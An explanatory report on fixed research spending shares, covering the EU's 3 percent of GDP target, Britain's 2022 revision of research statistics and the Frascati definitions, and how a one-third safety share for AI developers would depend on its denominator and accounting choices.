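# Fixed spending shares for research, and their use to fund AI safety against capability work

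## What a fixed research share is and how the ratio works

A share target is a rule or pledge that spending on something must reach a fixed fraction of a larger total. Governments have set such targets for research for decades. The best known dates from 2002, when the heads of the EU's member governments agreed that spending on research and development should rise to 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2010 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). More recently, 25 researchers proposed a share target for artificial intelligence (AI) in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). They called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use.

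In each case, the numerator is the spending that the target is meant to raise, and the denominator is the total that this spending is measured against. For the EU, the numerator is spending on research by anyone in the member states, and the denominator is GDP. For the AI developer, the numerator is spending on safety research, and the denominator is the developer's whole AI research budget.

A target is the level a ratio ought to reach, which can differ greatly for years from the level someone forecasts. The Brussels Times' *EU faces €560b R&D shortfall as innovation bottlenecks stifle growth* reports a European Commission estimate that the EU would need another €560 billion of investment to reach its 3 percent target by 2030, the current deadline. One can accept that estimate of the gap without expecting the EU to close it.

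A pledge is a promise by the party that will do the spending. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing capacity it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent systems, as the economist Li Gan notes in a model of how developers divide that capacity (Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A legal duty binds a named party and sets a consequence for falling short. The EU's 3 percent target is not a legal duty. A Council Recommendation confirmed it in November 2021, according to BHAS, the statistical agency of Bosnia and Herzegovina, but recommendations do not bind member states under EU law.

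### Safety research, capability research and compute

Compute is the processing capacity, in chips and chip-hours, that AI developers use to train, study and run models. Compute and skilled staff are a developer's scarcest resources, which is why some proposals state the safety share in compute instead of money. Gan divides compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. A chip in use for one of these is unavailable for the others.

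Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Examples include training a larger model and testing a more efficient training method.

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. For Bengio and colleagues, it covers ways to detect false but convincing output from a model, ways to understand how a model works internally, tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and defences against people who misuse AI. Researchers dispute where safety research ends and capability research begins, and some projects are clearly both.

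### The arithmetic of a ratio

Statisticians call the national ratio research intensity. UNESCO's *Research and development expenditure as a proportion of GDP* defines it as research and development spending (*R*) divided by the economy's total output (*Y*), or *r = R/Y*. For a company, *Y* is usually sales.

If research grows at the rate *g* and output at the rate *h*, the ratio is multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*) each period. For small rates, the ratio therefore grows at roughly *g* − *h*, the growth rate of research minus that of output. The consequences regularly surprise people who read the ratio as a measure of effort.

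In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Greece's research spending grew by 6.7 percent while its GDP fell by 9.8 percent, according to EKT's *Greek R&D expenditures and personnel increased in 2020*. Subtracting the GDP change from the spending change gives a rise in intensity of 16.5 percent, and the exact formula gives 18.3 percent. More than half of that rise came from the shrinking economy.

The EU's research intensity rose from 2.2 to 2.3 percent of GDP in 2020 even though research spending slipped from €312 billion to €311 billion, because GDP shrank faster (Science|Business, *EU R&D spending hits 2.3% of GDP as economies shrink during pandemic*, 2021). In 2021 spending grew by 6.9 percent, according to EUbusiness' *EU spending on R&D rose to EUR 331 bn in 2021*, but intensity fell from 2.30 to 2.27 percent because GDP rebounded faster. The ratio therefore makes 2020 look like a better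 year for European research than 2021. Price changes alone do not explain this. In the member countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, research spending grew by 4.9 percent after inflation in 2021 and GDP by 5.8 percent, so intensity fell there too (OECD (2023)).

The same subtraction explains why the ratio can barely change over a decade while spending rises substantially. Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025) shows that spending has risen 62.2 percent since 2014, while intensity has risen 0.1 percentage points, to 2.2 percent. To reach 3 percent by 2030, the ratio must grow by 36 percent in six years. Research spending would have to outgrow the economy by a little over 5 percent a year, compared with well under 1 percent a year over the previous decade.

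To raise the research share, research spending must grow faster than GDP, but a government directly controls neither GDP nor what businesses spend, as Adão Carvalho, an economist at the University of Évora, points out in Research Europe (2018). Businesses perform about two thirds of the EU's research. EU governments' own research budgets came to 0.69 percent of GDP in 2025, less than a quarter of the 3 percent target, according to Eurostat figures in *EU government budget allocations for R&D rise by 60%+ over decade* (Ergocun, 2026).

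The ratio can also change without any change in spending. In 2022 British statisticians greatly raised their estimates of research spending, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *The implications of revised R&D levels for policy and advocacy* (2022) concluded that the United Kingdom had probably already met its target of 2.4 percent.

### One developer, several denominators

Unlike a government, an AI developer decides most of what goes into both the numerator and the denominator of its ratio. This makes a safety share easier to reach than a national research target, but it also makes the choice of denominator matter more.

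A hypothetical developer has revenue of $10 billion, total spending of $12 billion and a research budget of $6 billion. It spends $0.3 billion of the research budget on safety and the remaining $5.7 billion on capability research. The last column shows how much safety spending a one-third target would require if the denominator stayed the same.

| Denominator | Size | Safety share | Safety spending at one third |
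|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | 3% | $3.3 billion |
| All spending | $12 billion | 2.5% | $4 billion |
| Research budget | $6 billion | 5% | $2 billion |
| Capability research | $5.7 billion | 5.3% | $1.9 billion |

So "a third for safety" could mean anything from $1.9 billion to $4 billion for the same company in the same year. The share can also be measured in compute, where it again depends on the total used. In a hypothetical example, Gan assumes that a developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety then gets 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute, which excludes the customers' share.

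Even careful authors can switch between measuring safety funding against the whole research budget and measuring it against capability funding. Bengio and colleagues describe their third of the research budget for safety as comparable to funding for capabilities. If everything outside safety is capability research, a third for safety leaves two thirds for capability, twice as much. Safety and capability funding are equal only if another third of the budget goes to neither.

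Suppose the invented developer accepts a target of spending one third of its research budget on safety. It could reach that share in three ways. It could keep the budget at $6 billion and move $1.7 billion from capability research to safety research, which would probably slow its capability work. It could leave capability research at $5.7 billion and add $2.55 billion of new safety spending, for a total of $8.55 billion, without slowing capability work. Or its accountants could find $1.7 billion of existing projects that pass for safety research and report them under that heading. This last practice, called relabelling, raises the reported share without changing the developer's activity.

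The developer can also change the ratio through its denominator, the research budget. If it books a $3 billion training run as a product cost instead of research, the research budget halves on paper and the safety share doubles from 5 to 10 percent.

The choice of denominator also affects how the share changes over time. Suppose the developer's revenue doubles to $20 billion the next year while its total research spending and its safety research spending each grow by half. Safety research is still 5 percent of the research budget, but it has dropped from 3 to 2.25 percent of revenue. A rule tied to revenue would base the obligation on commercial success, which is a poor guide to how risky the research is. A developer that had raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything would not have to fund any safety research. If revenue fell, the required spending would fall too, and an unchanged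 safety budget would look like a growing commitment. Something similar happened at established companies in 2020. Science|Business' *Research intensity up as COVID-19 infects corporate R&D spending*, citing the OECD, reported that research spending at most companies had grown faster, or fallen less, than revenue.

When a developer's compute is growing fast, a fixed share of it gives safety research more compute over time. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent safety share provides twice as much compute after half a year. This holds only if the share is calculated from the developer's current compute. At the same growth rate, a promise of one fifth of the compute the developer has on a given day would amount to a tenth of its compute six months later and a twentieth after a year.

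### Why governments intervene in research, and why safety is a stronger case

The main argument against leaving research budgets to companies is that other firms can copy or learn from a company's discoveries without paying for the research. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, call these knowledge spillovers the central market failure in the field. They cite an estimate, from three decades of data on American firms, that research returns about 60 percent to society and about 15 percent to the firm that does it. A firm that considers only its own return will turn down many projects that would be worth their cost to society as a whole. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports estimates of £5 to £20 in social value for each pound of research. The range is too wide for precise use, but even the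 lowest estimate is well above the cost of the research.

Advocates of research targets seldom mention that a market can also produce too much research. Bloom and colleagues point out that a firm may profit by taking customers from a rival without creating much value. They give the example of a drug company that spends billions on a medicine barely better than a competitor's and captures nearly the whole market. On their reading of the evidence, knowledge spillovers outweigh this effect, and countries do too little research overall. That supports doing more research than the market provides, but justifying 3 percent, or any other figure, would take much further work. Carvalho complains in Research Europe that most governments never give an economic rationale for the number they choose.

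A larger share of the benefit goes to others when the research is on AI safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist's idea of a public good, something that people can use without using it up and that no one can be shut out of, such as a stable climate. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe fits this description. The developer that pays to reduce the risk receives only a small part of the benefit, and its competitors benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for the others. An ordinary inventor gets sales and perhaps a patent in return for the expense, while a developer that moves staff and chips from capability to safety may end up with a weaker product.

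If rival developers spend heavily to stay a few months ahead of one another, some of their capability research may, as in the drug example, only shift customers between them. The market would then supply too much of that research and too little safety. This would explain why proposals for AI use the research budget as the denominator. Advocates of a safety share want to change the mix of research, while the EU wants to increase the total.

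The market-failure case is strongest for safety research on harms that would fall mostly on outsiders, or that no customer has yet met. Developers will do safety research that benefits them privately without a rule. Customers dislike models that leak their data or invent facts, for example, so developers are paid to fix those faults. Blomquist and colleagues also observe that some safety measures may advance capabilities, which gives developers another private reason to pursue them. If a share target counts both kinds of research equally, developers have an incentive to meet it with the profitable kind.

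### An input, not a result

A fixed share is appealing because it can be stated in one sentence, outsiders can check it against a published number, and it allows comparison between large and small countries or between developers of different sizes. The working paper *Corporate R&D* describes how research intensity began as an indicator for comparing countries and later became a policy target. It argues that the two uses belong together, since nobody can set a sensible target without knowing whether it is high or low for that kind of economy. *Targeting R&D*, an OECD working paper from the years after the 2002 summit, found that many member countries had already been setting such targets for at least 35 years. In AI, a fixed share also lets a regulator leave the choice of safety projects to the people doing the work, so the regulator does not have to know which ones are promising.

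A share target fixes spending, which is only one input to the results people want. Governments want research to bring new products, higher productivity and better health, and the public wants safety research to make harms fewer and smaller. An OECD witness, whose testimony to Canadian parliamentarians appears on openparliament.ca, described research as "just an input" and explained why the organisation had been critical of intensity goals. The witness argued that higher intensity should come out of a healthy process of innovation, and that once a government adopts the number as its goal, officials start to work backwards from it, asking how many researchers and which industries they would need to reach it. The witness also acknowledged that Europe's target had made policymakers pay more attention to innovation.

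Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had a related worry about the United Kingdom's 2.4 percent target. Official definitions of research leave out some kinds of innovation, so Nesta feared that a government pursuing an ambitious ratio might favour whatever the definitions count. A safety share could similarly favour projects that are easy to label as safety research and expensive to run. Because the ratio measures spending, not results, an experiment with a large computing bill that taught nobody anything would raise it far more than inexpensive work that prevented a serious accident.

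The natural alternative to a fixed share is a target for the result. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, and also a monthly ceiling on risk. A ceiling on risk is much closer to what people care about, but it is far harder to enforce than a share of compute. An inspector can count chips, but no instrument measures the monthly probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and informed people's estimates of it differ enormously.

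## How research spending is defined and measured

Checking a share target requires a definition of research spending. Most governments follow a standard that began as a common method for research surveys, drawn up by the OECD and national experts in Frascati, Italy, in June 1963. The current version, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), is the seventh edition. Countries outside the OECD also use it. The manual is meant to make research statistics comparable, and in the foreword the OECD declines to advise on policy targets that use them.

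### The Frascati definition

The OECD defines research and experimental development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for existing knowledge. An activity must meet all five of the OECD's criteria to count. It must be novel, which for a company means the findings are new to the business and not already used in the industry. It must be creative, so routine changes to a product do not count. Its outcome must be uncertain, meaning nobody can determine the result, cost or time needed in advance. It must be systematic, with a plan, a budget and records. Its results must be transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers can build on them.

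A company can meet the last criterion while keeping its results secret, as long as it records them for its own researchers. Failed experiments count as much as successful ones. An AI developer's unpublished safety work can therefore qualify. But adopting a rival's published safety technique fails the novelty criterion, so it does not count as research even if it makes the developer's model much safer.

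The OECD divides research into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and generates additional knowledge, to create or improve products or processes. In the manual's example from chemistry, studying a class of reactions is basic research, tuning one reaction to yield a useful plastic is applied research, and scaling up that process from the laboratory is experimental development. Development stops being research once the work no longer meets the five criteria, even if the product is still years from sale. The OECD concedes that finding this point for aircraft and weapons takes "engineering judgement".

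The three types depend mainly on the expected use of the results, so they don't separate safety research from capability research. In safety research, a study of how a language model stores facts could be basic research, and a new filter for dangerous requests could be experimental development. Capability research also includes both types.

### An AI developer's work under the manual

Under the OECD's rule for software, a project is research only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. The OECD classes new algorithms and original security techniques as research, but excludes business applications built with known methods, new features for users, and routine debugging once development has ended. Its software examples date from 2015 and include nothing like training a large language model, so the table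 below applies the closest rule to each of a developer's main activities.

| Activity | Research? | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a training method | Yes | New or more efficient algorithms count if they use new techniques |
| Large training run with a known recipe | Unclear | A first-of-its-line plant built with existing technology counts only for its extra experimental cost |
| Routine product testing | No | Routine tests do not count, even if research staff run them |
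| Red-teaming before release | Partly | Testing a prototype counts, but routine compliance with regulations does not |
| Monitoring deployed models | Mostly not | After-sales service does not count unless a problem calls for new research |
| Serving customers | No | Normal commercial production does not count |

The training run matters most because it can cost more than all of a developer's other research. There is a decent argument for counting it as research, since nobody knows in advance exactly what a larger model will be able to do, and chemists who scale up a known process are doing experimental development. But the developer already knows the method, and the run produces the model it will sell. The OECD faced a similar problem with the first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers, which engineers may build almost entirely with existing technology and which generate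 power or break ice as well as yielding data. It counts only the additional cost due to the project's experimental nature as research. Treating a training run the same way could leave most of its cost outside the research budget, though accountants could easily disagree in good faith about the classification.

Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into dangerous or forbidden behaviour to find its weaknesses. Under the prototype rule, testing counts as research until the developer has made the necessary modifications and the prototype has passed. Red-teaming that leads engineers to change the model would therefore count, and so would inventing a new kind of attack. Running the same set of attacks on every new model to satisfy a regulator looks much more like routine compliance.

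Medicine had the same difficulty, and statisticians settled it with a convention. To keep figures comparable across countries, they can count the first three phases of clinical trials, which come before a drug's approval, as research. Phase 4 trials, which continue after approval, count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. A similar convention for safety tests before a model's release would remove much of the doubt about whether red-teaming counts as research, but it would also let developers count some fairly mechanical testing.

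The manual's autopsy example is the closest parallel to monitoring. A routine autopsy to find the cause of death is medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is research. By the same reasoning, scanning conversations for known kinds of misuse is not research, while investigating a failure that nobody has seen before may well be.

The Frascati definition therefore fits safety work rather badly. Monitoring and routine testing may prevent more harm than a novel experiment, but a safety share based on this definition would exclude them. The hypothetical developer in the previous section spent $0.3 billion of its $6 billion research budget on safety, or 5 percent. If $0.1 billion of that went on monitoring and routine tests, excluding it from both the safety spending and the research budget would lower the share to 3.4 percent.

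### Surveys, GERD and BERD

National statisticians survey organisations that do research, ask how much each one spent, and scale up the answers to cover those they did not ask. Respondents mostly classify their own work, and the statisticians do not inspect each project. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2022), Britain's statistical agency, acknowledges that the definition is open to individual interpretation and that it cannot say how much this affects the figures.

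Business enterprise expenditure on research and development (BERD) is the total that businesses report spending on research they perform themselves. Gross domestic expenditure on research and development (GERD) also includes research performed by universities, government bodies and private non-profit organisations, and is the numerator of the national ratio. In Britain in 2024, GERD was £79.4 billion, of which businesses performed £55.6 billion, universities £17.9 billion, government £4.7 billion and non-profits £1.2 billion, according to ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026).

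GERD counts research in the country where it takes place, whoever pays for it, so the work of an American-owned laboratory in London is part of British GERD. ONS considers what performers spend a more reliable measure than the funding they receive, because they do not always use research money as the funder intended. Adding up performers' spending also avoids counting the same money twice. If an AI developer gives a university $10 million for safety research, national statisticians would record it as university research, because the university performs the work. If developers were required to spend a fixed share on safety, the developer would probably want to count the grant towards its share, and the rule would need to specify whether it could.

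Research spending includes current costs, such as wages, materials, electricity and rent (including rented cloud computing), and capital costs, which are purchases of things that last, such as laboratories and chips. Research statisticians record a capital purchase in full in the year it is made, while company accountants spread it over several years as depreciation, the yearly loss of value. If a developer buys $1 billion of chips for research and expects them to last five years, statisticians record $1 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards, while the developer's accountants might record $200 million a year. A competitor that rents the same chips reports a steady annual cost under both methods. A developer's safety share could therefore rise or fall sharply in a year when it bought hardware, even if its safety researchers used the same fraction of the chips throughout.

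Statisticians prefer to measure research staff in full-time equivalents rather than headcounts. One full-time equivalent is a full working year spent on research, so an engineer who spends 40 percent of the year on it counts as 0.4. Ten people who each spend a tenth of their time on safety research add up to one full-time equivalent. A developer could truthfully list all ten as safety researchers, but that would overstate how much safety work they do.

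### Classification by field and by purpose

To measure a safety share, statisticians would also have to sort research by purpose. The OECD's main classification sorts it by subject, into six broad fields and 42 narrower ones. Nearly all technical AI work falls under "computer and information sciences", so methods for making models more capable are in the same category as methods for detecting deceptive outputs.

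Governments also classify their research budgets by socio-economic objective, meaning the public purpose the money is meant to serve. The scheme that EU countries use has 14 objectives, including health, energy, the environment, industrial production and defence, but none for AI safety. Officials could plausibly file an AI safety grant under industrial production, defence or the general advancement of knowledge. The scheme covers only government budgets, while private developers pay for most of the AI research that a safety share would target.

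The joint research classification of Australia and New Zealand comes somewhat closer to having a category for AI safety, with a field for the fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems. Some safety research would fit there, but the field also includes work with little bearing on serious harm, and much technical safety research would fit more naturally under machine learning.

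A new category for AI safety is still possible. Governments have reported research spending on health and the environment for decades, and those categories are also defined by purpose. The OECD expects to keep revising its list of fields as new ones emerge. But these schemes work best when a project has one main purpose. A project that makes a model both more useful and easier to control could be counted as either capability or safety work, even if a statistical manual listed safety as a category.

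### The British revision of 2022

Even with an agreed definition, measurements of research spending can be far off. In the early 2020s the British government aimed to raise research spending to 2.4 percent of GDP by 2027. ONS (2021) put GERD at £38.5 billion in 2019, or 1.74 percent of GDP, so the share would have had to rise by 38 percent in eight years to reach the target. ONS warned that better methods might add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, but that range allowed only for improved figures from universities.

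Tax records revealed a much larger error in the figures for businesses. British companies can claim tax relief on research, and in the financial year 2020 to 2021 they claimed it on £11.2 billion more research spending than the £26.9 billion that the business survey had found for 2020. ONS observed that this was odd, because in most countries the survey gives the higher figure. The survey is usually higher because many companies that do research never claim the relief.

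The fault was in how ONS chose which companies to survey. It drew its sample from a list of companies known to do research, which it had built from questions in other business surveys. Those surveys covered every company with at least 250 employees but only a random selection of smaller ones. A small company that had never been sampled could not get onto the list, and ONS counted its research as zero. The method had changed little since the 1980s, when large companies did most of the research.

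ONS could not survey past years again, so it scaled up the answers it already had. For each product group and size of company, it estimated how many research performers there were among all registered businesses and divided this by the number on its list. For software developers with fewer than 100 employees, the result was 11.7 (ONS, 2022), so ONS counted each pound of research they had reported as £11.70. For small pharmaceutical companies, which ONS had mostly found already, the factor was only 1.1. The method assumes that the missing companies spend about as much on average as similar ones on the list, an assumption ONS checked against tax data. Many individual factors rest on small samples and could be well off. The total is more reliable, because every other version of the adjustment that ONS tried also raised it substantially.

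ONS revised its estimates of university research at the same time. It had been tracking money that came into universities for research, so it missed research that universities paid for out of their own surpluses. This spending was £4.9 billion in 2020, but earlier tables had shown it as zero. The old figures also left out some indirect costs, such as cleaning and guarding laboratories.

Revisions in two bulletins, ONS (2022) on business research and ONS (2022) on the national total, together raised measured research spending for 2019 by 55 percent.

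| Research performed in 2019 | Published in 2021 | Revised in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | £25.9 billion | £42.0 billion |
| Universities | £9.1 billion | £14.0 billion |
| All performers | £38.5 billion | £59.6 billion |
| Share of GDP | 1.74% | about 2.7% |

The last figure in the table is an estimate, because ONS declined to publish a ratio in 2022. National accountants count research as investment, which is part of GDP, so the revision would eventually raise GDP too. The 2021 figures imply a GDP of about £2.2 trillion, and even adding the whole £21 billion would lower the new ratio only from 2.69 to 2.67 percent. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) also arrived at 2.7 percent for 2019.

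Britain had therefore passed its target years early, apparently without anyone realising it at the time. The science minister, George Freeman, claimed that the country had surpassed 2.4 percent and said that the government would set a new target, according to Research Professional News' *Minister deems 2.4 per cent GDP target already surpassed*. Soft Machines' *Is the UK economy more R&D intensive than we've thought?*, a blog post on the revision, warned that a government short of money could declare "mission accomplished" and delay or cancel increases in public research.

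Whether reaching the target was a success depends on why the government chose it. The 2.4 percent figure reflected the OECD average in 2017, as CaSE points out, but by 2022 the average had risen to nearly 2.7 percent. Britain had reached the target without moving ahead of comparable countries. CaSE also found it puzzling that productivity growth had stayed weak when research intensity was so much higher than previously believed. This may be because the newly counted research, mostly in small companies, brings less benefit to the rest of the economy. If so, two countries with the same research intensity could get quite different benefits from their spending.

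The British error would not carry over directly to AI. The leading developers are few, large and well known, so a regulator would not overlook one because it had never been in a random sample. ONS made no adjustment for the 400 companies that spent the most on research. The university error is more relevant, because a developer pays for most of its safety work from its own funds, and its safety researchers share chips, engineers and security staff with the rest of the company. A survey that counted only money earmarked for safety would miss part of the cost of that work, while one that let developers assign shared costs as they liked could easily overstate it.

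ONS has since replaced the temporary adjustment with a survey whose sample is ten times the size of the old one, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *R&D in UK economic strategy*. Estimates of research intensity are still being revised. ONS (2024) put the 2022 figure at 2.77 percent, ONS (2025) lowered it to 2.69 percent, and the 2026 data put it at 2.73 percent, as reported in CaSE's *Overall R&D investment increased in cash and real terms in 2024*. The estimate for 2023 rose from 2.64 to 2.72 percent between the 2025 and 2026 editions, a bigger change than either edition showed between 2022 and 2023. This hardly matters for a national aspiration, but if a developer faced a fine for falling below a fixed share, a revision of that size could decide whether it had broken the rule. The rule would have to specify which edition of the figures was final.

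## What national research targets have achieved

### The Barcelona target

The EU leaders who set the 3 percent target in Barcelona in March 2002 were worried about falling behind the United States. *More Research for Europe* (2002), the European Commission policy paper that followed the summit, put the yearly gap between American and European research spending at more than €120 billion and attributed over 80 percent of it to lower funding by European companies. European research spending had stayed at around 1.9 percent of GDP for a decade, while the American figure had risen from 2.4 percent in 1994 to 2.7 percent in 2000. The leaders therefore wanted research spending to approach 3 percent of GDP by 2010, with business paying for two thirds of it, up from 56 percent.

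The second goal had two versions. *European Council agrees on R&D spending increase and calls for action*, a report by the EU's research news service CORDIS, says the leaders wanted business to supply two thirds of the new investment. The Commission's version was two thirds of total investment. If R&D spending rose from 1.9 to 3 percent of GDP, business funding would reach 1.8 percent of GDP under the first version and 2 percent under the second. The difference would be about €36 billion a year in an economy the size of the EU's in 2024.

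Under the Commission's version, business funding had to nearly double, from 1.06 to 2 percent of GDP. Funding from everyone else, mainly governments, had to rise only from 0.84 to 1 percent. The leaders had therefore promised an increase that would come mostly from businesses.

In its April 2003 action plan, the European Commission calculated that research spending would have to grow by 8 percent a year to meet the target for 2010. Eight years of such growth would raise spending by 85 percent. The ratio of research spending to GDP had to rise by only 58 percent, so the calculation is consistent with economic growth of about 2 percent a year. Research spending had grown by an average of 4.5 percent a year between 1997 and 2002, according to Research Money's *Remedies required quickly if Europe is to reach ambitious R&D*. At that pace, and with the same economic growth, the ratio would have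 reached about 2.3 percent in 2010.

*Targeting R&D*, by OECD economists, examines how much money and how many researchers the goal of 3 percent of GDP would require. The EU spent €164 billion on research in 2000, according to SSTI's *European Commission Wants R&D at 3% of GDP by 2010*. At 3 percent of GDP, it would have spent about €259 billion, or €95 billion more.

Finding enough researchers looked at least as hard as finding the money. Commission officials estimated at the time that the EU would need about 700,000 additional researchers, on top of replacements for those who retired. In 2002 the European Commission had already called the shortage of researchers a major constraint on reaching 3 percent. Nearly all of Europe's trained scientists and engineers had jobs, and some countries would struggle to replace retiring researchers even if spending did not rise. The research commissioner,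 Philippe Busquin, claimed that reaching the target would create 400,000 extra jobs every year after 2010 and raise GDP further, as Physics World's *Europe's gaps in R&D* (2003) reported.

### Two missed deadlines

The EU made almost no progress in the first few years. In *Europe's R&D*, written for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Bruno van Pottelsberghe (2008) found that research intensity was still just under 1.8 percent in 2006, having stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 percent since the early 1980s. His figures are lower than the Commission's partly because they include the poorer countries that had joined the EU since Barcelona.

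In 2010, research spending in the EU was around 2 percent of GDP. EU leaders kept the 3 percent target and moved the deadline to 2020 as part of an economic strategy called Europe 2020, under which national governments also set their own targets. The EU missed the second deadline too, reaching 2.3 percent in a year when the pandemic had shrunk GDP. The deadline is now 2030.

In 2024, the latest year with full figures, EU research spending rose by 3.6 percent to €403.1 billion, according to Eurostat. Via Baltica reported that its share of GDP fell from 2.26 to 2.24 percent because GDP rose faster. To reach 3 percent that year, the EU would have had to spend about €540 billion, €137 billion more than it did.

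Research spending has risen by 62 percent since 2014, or €154.5 billion, but its share of GDP has grown by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A tenth of a point was worth about €18 billion in 2024, so roughly seven eighths of the increase only kept research spending level with the economy. Some of the increase also reflected higher prices.

Governments' own research budgets fell from 0.73 percent of GDP in 2023 (Eurostat, 2024) to 0.71 percent in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, 2025) and 0.69 percent in 2025 (Ergocun), although the amount in euros rose each year. These are first estimates, which Eurostat may revise, but they suggest that the target has not protected public research budgets very well.

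The EU's goal for business was about the share of research that companies pay for. Companies performed 66.5 percent of research in 2024, measured by spending, which would meet the goal if they had also paid for that share. The two shares can differ because governments pay for some of the research in companies, and companies pay for some of the research in universities.

After two missed deadlines, some politicians want stronger commitments. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 399 to 78 for a resolution calling for 3 percent by 2030 and for national targets to support it, according to Mediafax's *Noua lege europeană a cercetării ar putea aduce schimbări pentru universități*. In December the Commission proposed a law on European research that would require governments to write multi-year research plans and would encourage them to raise spending, according to the European Commission's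 *ERA ACT*. But the proposal contains no binding national spending targets, according to *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a statement from EU-LIFE, an alliance of research institutes. Governments would remain free to decide their own funding, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune un Act privind Spațiul European de Cercetare*.

### How some countries passed 3 percent

In 2024 six EU countries spent at least 3 percent of GDP on research, according to Eurostat. Denmark (3.0 percent), Germany (3.1), Austria (3.3) and Belgium (3.4) reached that level after the Barcelona summit. Sweden and Finland had reached it before the summit, and their shares are now lower than they were then, at 3.6 percent in Sweden, down from 3.8, and 3.2 percent in Finland, down from 3.4.

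Some countries outside the EU have reached much higher ratios of research spending to GDP. South Korea's ratio rose from 3.89 percent in 2014 to 4.96 percent in 2023, and the American ratio rose from 2.71 to 3.45 percent, according to Eustat's *Expenditure on R&D (% GDP) per country* (2025). Israel has the highest ratio in the world, at around 6 percent, even though its official figure leaves out most military research.

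The best-supported explanation for these differences is industrial structure. Companies that make drugs, computers or aircraft spend a far larger share of their revenue on research than companies that process food or run hotels. Luxembourg specialises in finance, and research statistics miss much of the work that goes into a new financial product. A low ratio there is therefore weak evidence that its companies are neglecting innovation.

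Van Pottelsberghe and a colleague tested this explanation with data on about 20 industries in 10 countries from 1991 to 2002. In effect, they compared research by Finnish electronics companies with research by electronics companies elsewhere, rather than comparing Finland with Italy. A country's mix of industries explained the differences in business research much better than anything else about the country. After allowing for that mix, only Sweden and the United States still stood out. Finland and Japan spent about as much as expected for their industries.

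American states differ even more than EU countries do. In 2004 New Mexico's research intensity was 8 percent, mostly because of federally funded research centres, while Wyoming's was 0.4 percent. Both states had the same federal government, patent system and language. Nobody seems to think Wyoming's research policy has failed, or that the state should aim for 3 percent.

In 2002 the Commission argued that industrial structure could not fully explain the research gap with the United States, because European companies in most industries spent a smaller share of sales on research than American ones. By 2007, as van Pottelsberghe points out, it had concluded that individual European companies did not do less research than American companies in the same sector, and that the main cause was the mix of industries. If the later explanation is right, a target is much harder to meet. A government can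 offer a company a tax credit to do more research, but replacing a country's hotels and food companies with drug and software companies could take a generation, if it is possible at all.

Van Pottelsberghe's figures also show who paid for research in the countries whose ratios rose. The table gives funding as a percentage of GDP in 1995 and 2006, or the closest available years.

| | Business, 1995 | Business, 2006 | Government, 1995 | Government, 2006 |
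|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Denmark | 0.82 | 1.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Austria | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Sweden | 2.17 | 2.55 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Germany | 1.31 | 1.68 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| EU | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| United States | 1.51 | 1.70 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

In Finland, business funding rose by 0.95 percentage points and government funding by 0.08. Much of the business money came from the phone maker Nokia and its suppliers, and the national ratio fell when Nokia's phone business collapsed. Finland's research intensity declined by 0.45 percentage points in the decade to 2022, according to EU Reporter. In South Korea, Samsung and a few other conglomerates also do much of the research, and they grew during decades of government support for technology. In Israel, foreign technology companies run many of the laboratories. They were drawn partly by engineers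 who trained in the army and partly by public programmes that supported start-ups.

Sweden is harder to explain, since its companies do more research than their industries would suggest. Van Pottelsberghe thinks the reason is probably its universities, which spent more on research relative to GDP than those of any other OECD country. Their discoveries give companies ideas to develop. Science|Business' *How to fix the EU's R&D statistics* gives the same explanation without qualifying it. The explanation is plausible, and the four countries with the highest university research intensity in van Pottelsberghe's comparison also had the highest business research intensity. But causation could also run the other way, since rich technology companies pay for university research and their taxes help governments fund it.

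### How often governments keep their promises

*Wishful thinking about R&D policy targets* (Carvalho, 2018), the largest study of the subject, covers 112 targets for research intensity from 45 countries and the EU. Governments set them between 1990 and 2011, as Carvalho explained in Research Europe, and met only two, one in Finland and one in Denmark. These countries also had the largest increases in business funding of any EU country in van Pottelsberghe's data, so their success may owe more to their companies than to their targets.

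Most of the failures were large. Carvalho (2021), in *Goals-based R&D policy*, measured each miss against the government's planned increase. If a country started at 1 percent, aimed for 2 percent and reached 1.3 percent, it missed by 70 percent. In 67 percent of his cases, the country missed by 40 to 100 percent. In another 17 percent, research intensity fell.

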